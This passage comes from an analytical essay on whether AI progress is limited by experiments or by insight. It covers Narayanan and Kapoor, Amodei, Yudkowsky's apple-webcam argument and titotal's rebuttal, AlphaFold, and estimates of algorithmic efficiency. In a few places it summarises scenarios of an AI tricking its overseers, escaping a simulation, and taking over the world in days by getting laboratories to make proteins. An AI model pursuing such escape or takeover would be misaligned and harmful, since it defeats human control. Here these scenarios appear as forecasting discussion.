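Lambert proposed watching the share of computing power that companies devote to research rather than to serving customers. He reasoned that companies would put research first if a little more of it produced very rapid progress, so a falling share would support his view and a rising share would count against it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research and development as on inference in 2024, but a single year can't show a trend. A falling share would also be ambiguous, because a company might shift chips to serving customers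 simply to raise money. A more direct test would be whether AI systems are better than experienced researchers at picking which risky ideas will succeed in large training runs.

### Learning from use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from progress in useful applications. They argue that the slow experiments happen outside the laboratory, because progress in applications depends on experience in the real world.

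The argument's main comparison is between self-driving cars and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That cycle took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

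Laboratory tests can also miss problems that appear in use. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

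Narayanan and Kapoor expect such problems in many fields. Much of an organization's knowledge is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies probably won't let AI developers expand these quickly.

Like Hanson's point about Engelbart's tools, this applies more to the economy than to a takeoff inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case doesn't depend on slow progress in methods. They allow that AI might speed up that progress without limit, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan on recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan doesn't expect to be an exception to the usual slow pattern of adoption.

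Narayanan and Kapoor do suggest some limits on methods. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for most of the past decade they have relied on a single architecture, the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, whose study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But these are habits of human researchers, and AI systems might not share them. If researchers are neglecting good ideas because they follow the crowd, that supports the case for insight.

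In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would change Narayanan's mind. Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that an AI might practice on games and simulations and then need very little real experience. For example, ten million rounds of video games might reduce the number of real examples it needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that transfer on this scale would count against his thesis. He said the most convincing result would be a real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. Such a system would impress him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

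Cotra also asked about an AI company that let its systems make important decisions across its business, including how to spend large sums. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views too. His thesis is therefore more testable than it first appears, although some of the relevant evidence is inside companies that don't have to publish it.

### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

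Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology, looked for a position between the two camps in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He didn't think they would solve every problem in days, but he also didn't think a shortage of data would leave them with little to add.

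Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would gain from a little more intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and scientific progress can likewise be limited by something other than intelligence. Experiments may be slow, or the data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits can delay a good idea, and physics can make it impossible. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

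Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least 10 times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

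Amodei is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. He doubts that AI could get started so quickly, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and each takes a minimum amount of time. After that delay, a great deal of work could go on in parallel. Kelly's argument from calendar time therefore still applies in Amodei's estimate, but as a delay of some years rather than a permanent limit on speed.

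In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote little about AI that improves AI. He said in a footnote that this would probably happen but would have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it. A LessWrong commenter on the essay objected that he seemed to assume AI would stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why progress would stop there. The objection is fair, because slow cells and clinical trials limit what a smarter AI could do for medicine but not how smart the AI could become.

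Amodei has since put much more weight on this feedback. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and already speeding up work on the next generation of systems. He thought AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. He based this partly on what he had seen inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't easily check. He also repeated that the physical world might limit a powerful AI's speed, so he hasn't withdrawn the earlier argument.

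Amodei's figures for biology make his position fairly easy to check once AI of the kind he describes exists. Major discoveries should rise from about one a year to ten or more. If the rate stays near one for several years, experiments or data were the real limit, much as Kelly said. If a century of progress arrives in the first year, Amodei was wrong to think the delay unavoidable.

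## How much can be learned by thinking about data already in hand

Kelly believed that the published literature lacks the data needed to work out how cells age. Yudkowsky believes that people learn only a small part of what they could from their data. Both could be right, because data can hold far more than people have found in them and still lack the answer to a particular question. How much an AI could learn without new experiments therefore depends on both what the existing data contain and how clever the AI is.

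### Evidence in bits

Information theory measures evidence in bits. One bit can halve the number of possibilities. In the game of twenty questions, a good yes-or-no question rules out half the things the other player might have in mind, so its answer is worth one bit. Twenty such answers can single out one thing from about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Suppose a scientist starts with a billion equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Ten bits of evidence leave about a million, 20 bits leave about a thousand, and 30 bits leave one. With fewer than 30 bits, several hypotheses would fit the evidence equally well, and even a perfect reasoner could only guess among them.

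The same sum works for probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to update beliefs on new evidence,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Each bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of two, so it doubles the odds. The scientist's odds start at about one to a billion, and 30 bits bring them to roughly even. Seven more bits multiply them by 128, which makes the scientist more than 99 percent sure. The scientist therefore needs most of the evidence to find the right hypothesis, and only a little more to become confident in it.

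These are minimums, and people may need far more data. Suppose they get only a thousandth of a bit, on average, from each yes-or-no observation. They would need 30,000 observations to get the 30 bits, while an AI that got a full bit from each would need 30. An AI a million times cleverer would still need 30, since a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit on average.

### How Einstein could be so sure

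Yudkowsky used this way of counting in *Einstein's Arrogance* to explain a remark by Einstein. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test General Relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity comes from the curvature of space and time. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

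Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds. There are so many possible equations that Einstein must have needed a great deal of evidence just to single out the right ones as worth considering. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of the theory and almost no more. So he probably had good reason to be confident in the equations by the time he wrote them down.

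Hanson objected, in a comment on *Einstein’s Arrogance*, that most theorists think they are right and most of them are wrong, so Einstein might simply have been "a lucky draw from the same process". If a thousand physicists each had 20 of the 30 bits they needed and guessed the rest, each would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly, and there would be about a 62 percent chance that at least one of them did. People would then remember the lucky guesser as a genius.

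Yudkowsky accepted part of this in *Einstein's Speed*. He wrote that history books record whoever reached the truth first from the least evidence, which makes this kind of reasoning look more reliable than it is. But Einstein succeeded several times, which luck alone can't easily explain. In the example above, a physicist who succeeded by luck would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it again.

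The source of Einstein's evidence matters more for AI. He had almost no measurements that conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, apart from a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Instead, he asked what kind of law would fit with the other laws of physics. Someone in a closed room can't tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein wanted something similar to hold for acceleration. He also knew that an object's weight is always proportional to how hard it is to push, which looks like a coincidence in Newton's theory. He then wrote down the simplest theory he could find with the properties he wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein was still learning from data, mostly data that other physicists had collected for other purposes.

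Yudkowsky slightly overstates Einstein's record when he adds that Einstein reasoned in this way for years without making a mistake that he needed further evidence to correct. In 1911, according to American Scientist's *Judging Einstein*, Einstein predicted that the Sun would deflect starlight by 0.85 arcseconds, about half of what his finished theory implies. He fixed that error by thinking. But in 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used an early version of the theory to calculate the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and got less than half of the observed value, which Einstein later gave as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. The observations of Mercury were decades old by then, so the episode still supports the view that much can be learned from old data. It also shows that Einstein's principles weren't enough to keep him from error without that data.

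### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in *That Alien Message*, a short story he posted in May 2008 about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, and over a month and a half people receive about 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. They have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. By the third picture, they have worked out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and they can correct their equations for how those objects move.

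The senders are rather dim beings who live outside our universe and are running it as a simulation. People eventually learn to communicate with them, trick them and escape, which takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion years of human time. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Even in this story, the humans use more than the pictures. Before they escape, they read the aliens' physics papers and get the aliens' laboratories to make proteins for them.

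Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented General Relativity by the third frame. Seeing acceleration takes three frames, because two show only how far the apple has moved and the third shows whether its speed has changed. He added that the AI might guess the theory from the first frame if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

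The exact claim is only that General Relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and the AI might still prefer Newton's theory. A summary in a later repost on the forum LessWrong makes an even weaker claim, that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers gets from one or two frames to something like Galileo's account of gravity, in which things fall with constant acceleration.

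Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data, but he thought it was far beyond anything the people in his story achieve. His benchmark was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that would take infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and updates them all on the evidence.

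In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a detailed reply to Yudkowsky, but it argues against a stronger claim than he made. In that stronger version, the AI would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list after three frames, and would consider General Relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal acknowledges the weaker reading, but answers that a monkey with a typewriter could also produce the right equation, and that what matters is whether the AI could do anything with what it had learned.

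titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach the AI a great deal. If the apple turned slightly as it fell, the AI could infer that it was a solid object in three dimensions, and it could soon work out that the apple was accelerating. After that it would learn less and less. Frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

Even Newton's law would be hard to find. Under that law all masses attract each other, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together, so the video would look like evidence against it. In ten seconds, the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart would move each of them by only about a billionth of a meter. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but the argument still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish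 needed one that weighed about 160 kilograms, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. An AI with only a webcam could equally conclude that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. titotal also reveals that both pictures in the post are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's law nor Einstein's theory.

General Relativity is much further out of reach, as a rough estimate shows. When an object falls from a height h, Einstein's prediction differs from Newton's by a fraction of order gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one meter,

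gh/c² ≈ (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a more exact one wouldn't change the conclusion. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶ meters is less than a tenth of the width of a proton. Even if the camera could locate the apple to within a hundredth of a millimeter, the difference would be about 100 billion times too small to detect.

The AI couldn't make up for this by watching more apples. Averaging reduces random errors only in proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, so the AI would need about 10²² frames. A camera that takes 60 frames a second would have to run for about 5 trillion years. Even that many frames wouldn't be enough in practice, because errors from air currents and flaws in the camera don't average out the same way.

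The two theories predict the same video, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the video provides zero bits of evidence for choosing between them. No reasoner, however able, can separate two theories using data on which they agree. A better reasoner can only start with better prior odds. titotal thinks any sensible reasoner would start by favoring Newton's law because it is simpler. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved spaces might find General Relativity about as simple and would keep considering it.

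That defense seems good enough for Yudkowsky's exact claim, which was only that the AI would consider the theory. But it makes the claim much less useful as support for a fast takeoff. The AI would be no better at telling Einstein's theory from Newton's after a million frames than it was after three, and it would be considering many other theories too.

titotal grants that no real AI would have so little to go on. Even so, the same problem comes up in AI research. Suppose that two training methods work equally well in every small model anyone has built, but that one of them is far better in large models. An AI could read every published result and still not know which to choose. It might get the answer from a general theory of how models change as they grow, much as Einstein learned about gravity from the rest of physics. Whether the existing data are rich enough to support such a theory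 is a separate question, and cleverness alone doesn't settle it.

### Answers that take too long to compute

Sometimes the data contain the answer, but finding it takes too much computing. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, makes this argument. It calls everything that follows from a set of data the "maximum inference" and argues that no real system will come close to reaching it. For example, an intercepted coded message may contain everything a spy needs to read it, but the spy could run a computer for longer than the age of the universe without finding the key.

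The post's main example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is less convincing. The post claims that for a couple of hundred cities, this would take more work than the fastest computers could do in the lifespan of the universe. That is true if they try every possible route. But in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. They used methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once, which is what Yudkowsky means by an insight.

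The author also doubts that a superintelligence could start out knowing nothing, as the one with the webcam does. A mind learns quickly by reusing ideas it already has, and those ideas usually come from a great deal of earlier data. This fits what Einstein did. The need for earlier data is less of an obstacle for an AI that begins with most of what people have written, as language models do.

### Choosing the next question

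So far the AI has had no choice over what data it gets. In a footnote to his 2013 report, Yudkowsky mentions that a learner can learn much faster by asking its own questions than by only seeing the answers to someone else's.

Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a new material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a researcher wants to find that temperature to within about one degree. If the researcher has only records of tests at random temperatures, it will take on the order of 1,000 of them before two happen to fall close enough on either side of the threshold. A researcher who can choose the temperatures will start at 500, then test at 750 if the material survives or 250 if it fails. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten are enough.

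| Precision, as a share of the range | Random examples (order of magnitude) | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

This is because each chosen test gives a full bit of information. Most of the random ones give almost none, because the researcher can already predict their results. For example, if the material has already failed at 600 degrees, another test at 900 adds no information.

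This supports both sides of the dispute. A clever researcher with a laboratory needs one hundredth as many tests as someone who has to rely on existing data, so intelligence can replace a great deal of experiment. But the researcher still has to run those tests, so an AI that could only read would not have this advantage, however well it reasoned.

The ten tests have to happen one after another, but extra equipment can shorten the wait. With 31 ovens, the researcher could finish in two rounds, and with 1,000, in one. An AI might therefore run more experiments than it needs to save time.

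The saving also depends on knowing what kind of answer to look for. If the material failed only within a single one-degree band, halving the range would be useless. Without a hint about where the band was, even a genius would have to test about 500 temperatures on average to find it. Real research problems probably lie between these cases, and nobody knows where most of AI research falls.

### Fast minds and slow instruments

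In the same report, Yudkowsky asked whether very fast thinking would help an AI with slow instruments, and answered that it depends on the field. Mathematicians are limited only by how fast they can think, while particle physicists have to wait for someone to build an accelerator. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, he argued, would still have to wait for telescope time.

He thought most fields were more like mathematics in this respect, and his evidence was that most laboratories close overnight. Astronomers would never leave a major telescope idle on a clear night, because they don't have enough telescope time. If a laboratory leaves its equipment idle while everyone sleeps, the researchers must be the scarce resource.

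This observation supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory that runs for 40 hours a week leaves its equipment idle for the other 128, so researchers who never slept could use it about four times as much. The equipment would then be running all the time, and thinking a thousand times faster would help only if it led to better experiments. AI companies don't turn off their computing clusters at night, so by Yudkowsky's test, AI research may already be closer to astronomy than to the average laboratory.

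Yudkowsky then considered whether fast-thinking AI researchers could end up waiting for clumsy robotic hands, since instruments and robots have improved more slowly than computers. He answered that people have had little reason to build faster hands, because slow human brains would still have held up the work. Once instruments became the limit, investors would fund better ones. But he also noted that building a new instrument takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. That wait could slow a takeoff, much as the late neutrons slowed the Chicago reactor.

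He replied to this last point that if an AI could work out the shapes of proteins purely by thinking, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". By this he meant machines built with control over individual molecules, which could then quickly build better instruments. A superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to make advanced tools, but a modern one would have laboratories that can make proteins to order, cameras that work in trillionths of a second, and huge amounts of existing data. He compared such an AI to a civilization locked in a box, extracting everything it could from each bit of data and planning the quickest route to better tools.

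Yudkowsky allowed for the waiting. In a footnote he imagined an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that, from its point of view, it had to wait 20,000 years for its proteins to arrive. More recently, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours are spent riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times as fast would cut the journey to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only 2.5 times as fast. For the same reason, the page accepts that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster. Like *Think Twice*, it adds that cleverer researchers could also reduce the time spent on experiments.

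### What happened with proteins

The step about proteins is the only part of this argument that has since been tested. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quite easily, but finding the shape used to take months or years of laboratory work, often because researchers had to grow crystals of the protein and study them with X-rays.

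In 2013 some of the best predictions of protein shapes came from Foldit, an online game in which volunteers try to fold proteins by hand. Yudkowsky correctly took this as a sign that better algorithms could make much more accurate predictions. In 2020 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered a system called AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a regular competition to predict protein shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. For about two thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as the experiments. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

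DeepMind didn't have to determine any new protein structures in a laboratory to do this. AlphaFold got much of its information from comparing the sequences of related proteins in different species. When two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so patterns of mutation show which parts are close. Biologists had been collecting these sequences for decades, and they contained much more information about shape than anyone had extracted. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people learn too little from the data they have.

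But AlphaFold needed far more data than three frames of an apple. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which experimenters had been filling since 1971. The team also had to experiment with the software, redesigning it after the first version won the previous competition, in 2018, but with much lower accuracy. AlphaFold made many later experiments unnecessary, but only because it could learn from the results of earlier ones.

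Nearly six years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has built the kind of molecular machine Yudkowsky described. This suggests that predicting protein shapes was a smaller part of the problem than his argument implied. A designer also has to know how the parts move, how tightly they bind to each other, and whether they will work in the crowded interior of a cell. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with DNA and many drug-like molecules, but a predicted fit doesn't show that a machine will work or that a drug is safe. None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because he had in mind a superintelligence that could use its knowledge of proteins to design whatever it needed next, and AlphaFold can't do that.

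Biologists still use these tools' predicted shapes to interpret their measurements and decide what to test, and designers have used the tools to create many proteins that don't exist in nature. Designers still have to make the candidates in a laboratory to see which ones work, and many don't. With enough examples, an AI might one day learn to predict which will work. However, there is no archive of measurements of protein movements comparable to the Protein Data Bank, which took experimenters about 50 years to fill.

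## Where past gains in AI came from

AlphaFold needed new ideas as well as decades of experimental data, but it is only one system. Language models have a longer record, with hundreds published over more than a decade. If most of their improvement came from a few large ideas, that supports the view that insight will drive a takeoff. Improvement from many small changes that researchers had to test one by one would instead support the view that a takeoff depends on accumulated experiment.

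### How fast the software has improved

The simplest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of ability, find the models that have reached it, and see how fast their training compute fell. But companies often keep their compute secret, so the trend may rest on a handful of models. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in a 2026 post for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would mean that efficiency grows fivefold every month, or 244 million times in a year.

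A second approach fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error, L, from its number of adjustable parameters, N, and the amount of text it trains on, D:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the error that no model could avoid, and researchers estimate a, b, α and β from the data. To account for better algorithms, Ho and colleagues let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a newer model is treated as having more parameters and training data than it really has. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of nearly three each year. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the period than better algorithms did.

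That estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, included some of the later stages by using METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They compared models of different sizes within two families and estimated that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. To explain this alone, compute would have had to grow nearly 14-fold a year, but it grew roughly fourfold. That leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better software, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 37.

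Ho's best guess is now 10 times a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He draws on several studies, including one by Aaron Scher with a median of 16 times a year, and admits that his answer could easily change. He also accepts a serious criticism from Parker Whitfill of his 2024 study, which assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the estimate much too low or too high, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

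Ho still thinks severalfold annual gains are likely, because different methods support this. But we can't tell from a growth rate which ideas produced the growth.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out how much particular changes contributed to the total efficiency gain. They calculate that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

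They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets. The team trained small Transformers with and without several standard improvements, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. They tested different optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), ways to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and ways to represent word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference.

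The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, predicted an improvement of 21.7 times, but the team measured only 7.9 times when they combined all the changes in one model. They then included published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. That brought the total to about 76 times, still nearly 300 times too small.

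The missing gains seem to come from size. Before the Transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer lets each word draw directly on the words before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of the training compute, C:

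Transformer: L − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's error falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows. To match a Transformer using compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at a higher error to 29 times at a lower one.

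An improvement like this is scale-dependent, meaning that it saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Most later refinements don't seem to be scale-dependent. When the team removed four of the main post-2017 changes from a Transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. The other important scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 DeepMind model.

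Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is measured on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. Measured this way, two changes produced 88 percent of the progress. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of an earlier version, gave 91 percent for the larger budgets of 2025.

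These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a 2017 model, and the largest model had 29 million parameters. The training runs of 2023 used more than ten thousand times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the results of the small experiments held fixed. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

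The finding that the two large changes accounted for most of the progress is more robust than the estimate of total progress. It held in every version of the calculation that the team tried. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that scale-dependent ideas may matter even more, because Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture of experts a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies found that its advantage also grows with compute. One estimated the advantage at 7 times for a run of 10²² operations, and the other at 20 times for a run of 10²⁰.

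### Why both sides can claim this result

The table seems to support the view that insight drives AI progress, since one change of architecture contributed far more than all the small refinements combined. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of gradual refinement broken by rare jumps, and suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei describing a similar pattern inside AI companies. He says companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. About thirteen 1.2x improvements would equal one 10x improvement if their gains multiplied fully, but the ablation experiments suggest that they often don't.

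The same result also supports the other side, because an idea that helps mainly at large scale may be hard to recognize in a small test. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tried it mostly on small models, which had plenty of memory, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew. When Josephson's team added it to a small version of GPT-2, they found no gain in training efficiency. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small models and then turn out to be disappointing in large ones.

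The Transformer is a poor example of a hidden idea, though. It was several times better than the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' smaller comparisons, so a small test would have shown its advantage. One such test couldn't directly show that the advantage would eventually grow to several hundredfold. A series of small tests at different sizes might have hinted at this, and Gundlach and colleagues ran such a series in three days. But they already knew which two designs to compare, and they could draw on years of other people's work on how to train them.

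Forethought adds that more compute makes good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, one that should have been 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM might still be 100 times as efficient when badly built, and researchers could hardly miss that. Large experiments can therefore make up for poor judgment, which matters for how much AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

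Because some gains depend on scale, the measured growth rate also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers invented nothing new and only trained larger mixture-of-experts Transformers each year, efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, if the gain from mixture of experts is fixed. So some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be one old idea that helps more as training runs get larger. For a small run of 10¹⁶ operations, they think all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than chips improved over a decade.

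Results in image recognition had already hinted at this. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of pictures correctly halved about every eight months. For 88 percent accuracy, the same method gave a halving time of less than three weeks. They took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, but one would also expect larger gains at higher performance if the best new ideas were scale-dependent.

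### How much of the progress is better data

Most of these estimates call any gain "algorithmic" if extra compute doesn't explain it. That includes gains from better training data, which is why Beren Millidge objects to the term in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

Ho finds much of this argument convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain each year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between them, yet their designs are not that different. Meanwhile, developers had moved from raw web pages to text that they filtered heavily or generated with other models. They also spent heavily on training data. One supplier, Surge AI, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

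Training a small model to imitate a larger one can save an especially large amount of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train. But the 3 percent doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Ho isn't sure that better data can explain the whole gain, since some studies that try to exclude models trained this way still find very fast progress.

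In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer text with those from newer training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text matched the effect of using 12 times as much compute, while switching to the newer recipe matched 3.7 times. Making both changes matched about 15 times as much compute, or 1.57 times per year over six years. The two gains overlap, since multiplying them would predict 44 times.

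Filtering data might matter less for larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so removing low-quality data helps it a lot, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the training recipes were unimportant. Very large runs can fail in many ways, such as running out of memory or suddenly making enormous adjustments to the model's parameters. Much of the research on models went into preventing such failures. Efficiency measures barely reflect this work because they compare runs that succeeded. The Transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage was available in 2023 only because many people had found ways to train Transformers at that size. This supports Hanson's claim that big ideas depend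 on many small ones.

The data results also fit his emphasis on what a mind knows. People seem to improve data mainly by trial. They choose a filter, train a small model on what is left, and check the score. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could do much of this work. Progress in data would then depend on experiments, but quick ones that an AI could run in large numbers. However, most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selected from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from better selection are limited.

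### How researchers find improvements

Many refinements begin as a plausible guess and are kept because they work. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer, changed the first step in the layers where it processes each word separately. His versions make two calculations from the same input and multiply the results, so one can control how much of the other passes through. He tried several versions with the same number of parameters and about the same amount of computation as the original. The best ones predicted text slightly better and did well on most of the language tasks he tried.

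Shazeer offered no theory of why this worked and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Developers adopted it anyway, and one of his versions, SwiGLU, is now standard in many language models. Gundlach and colleagues included it in their modern Transformer and found only a small gain from changes of this kind.

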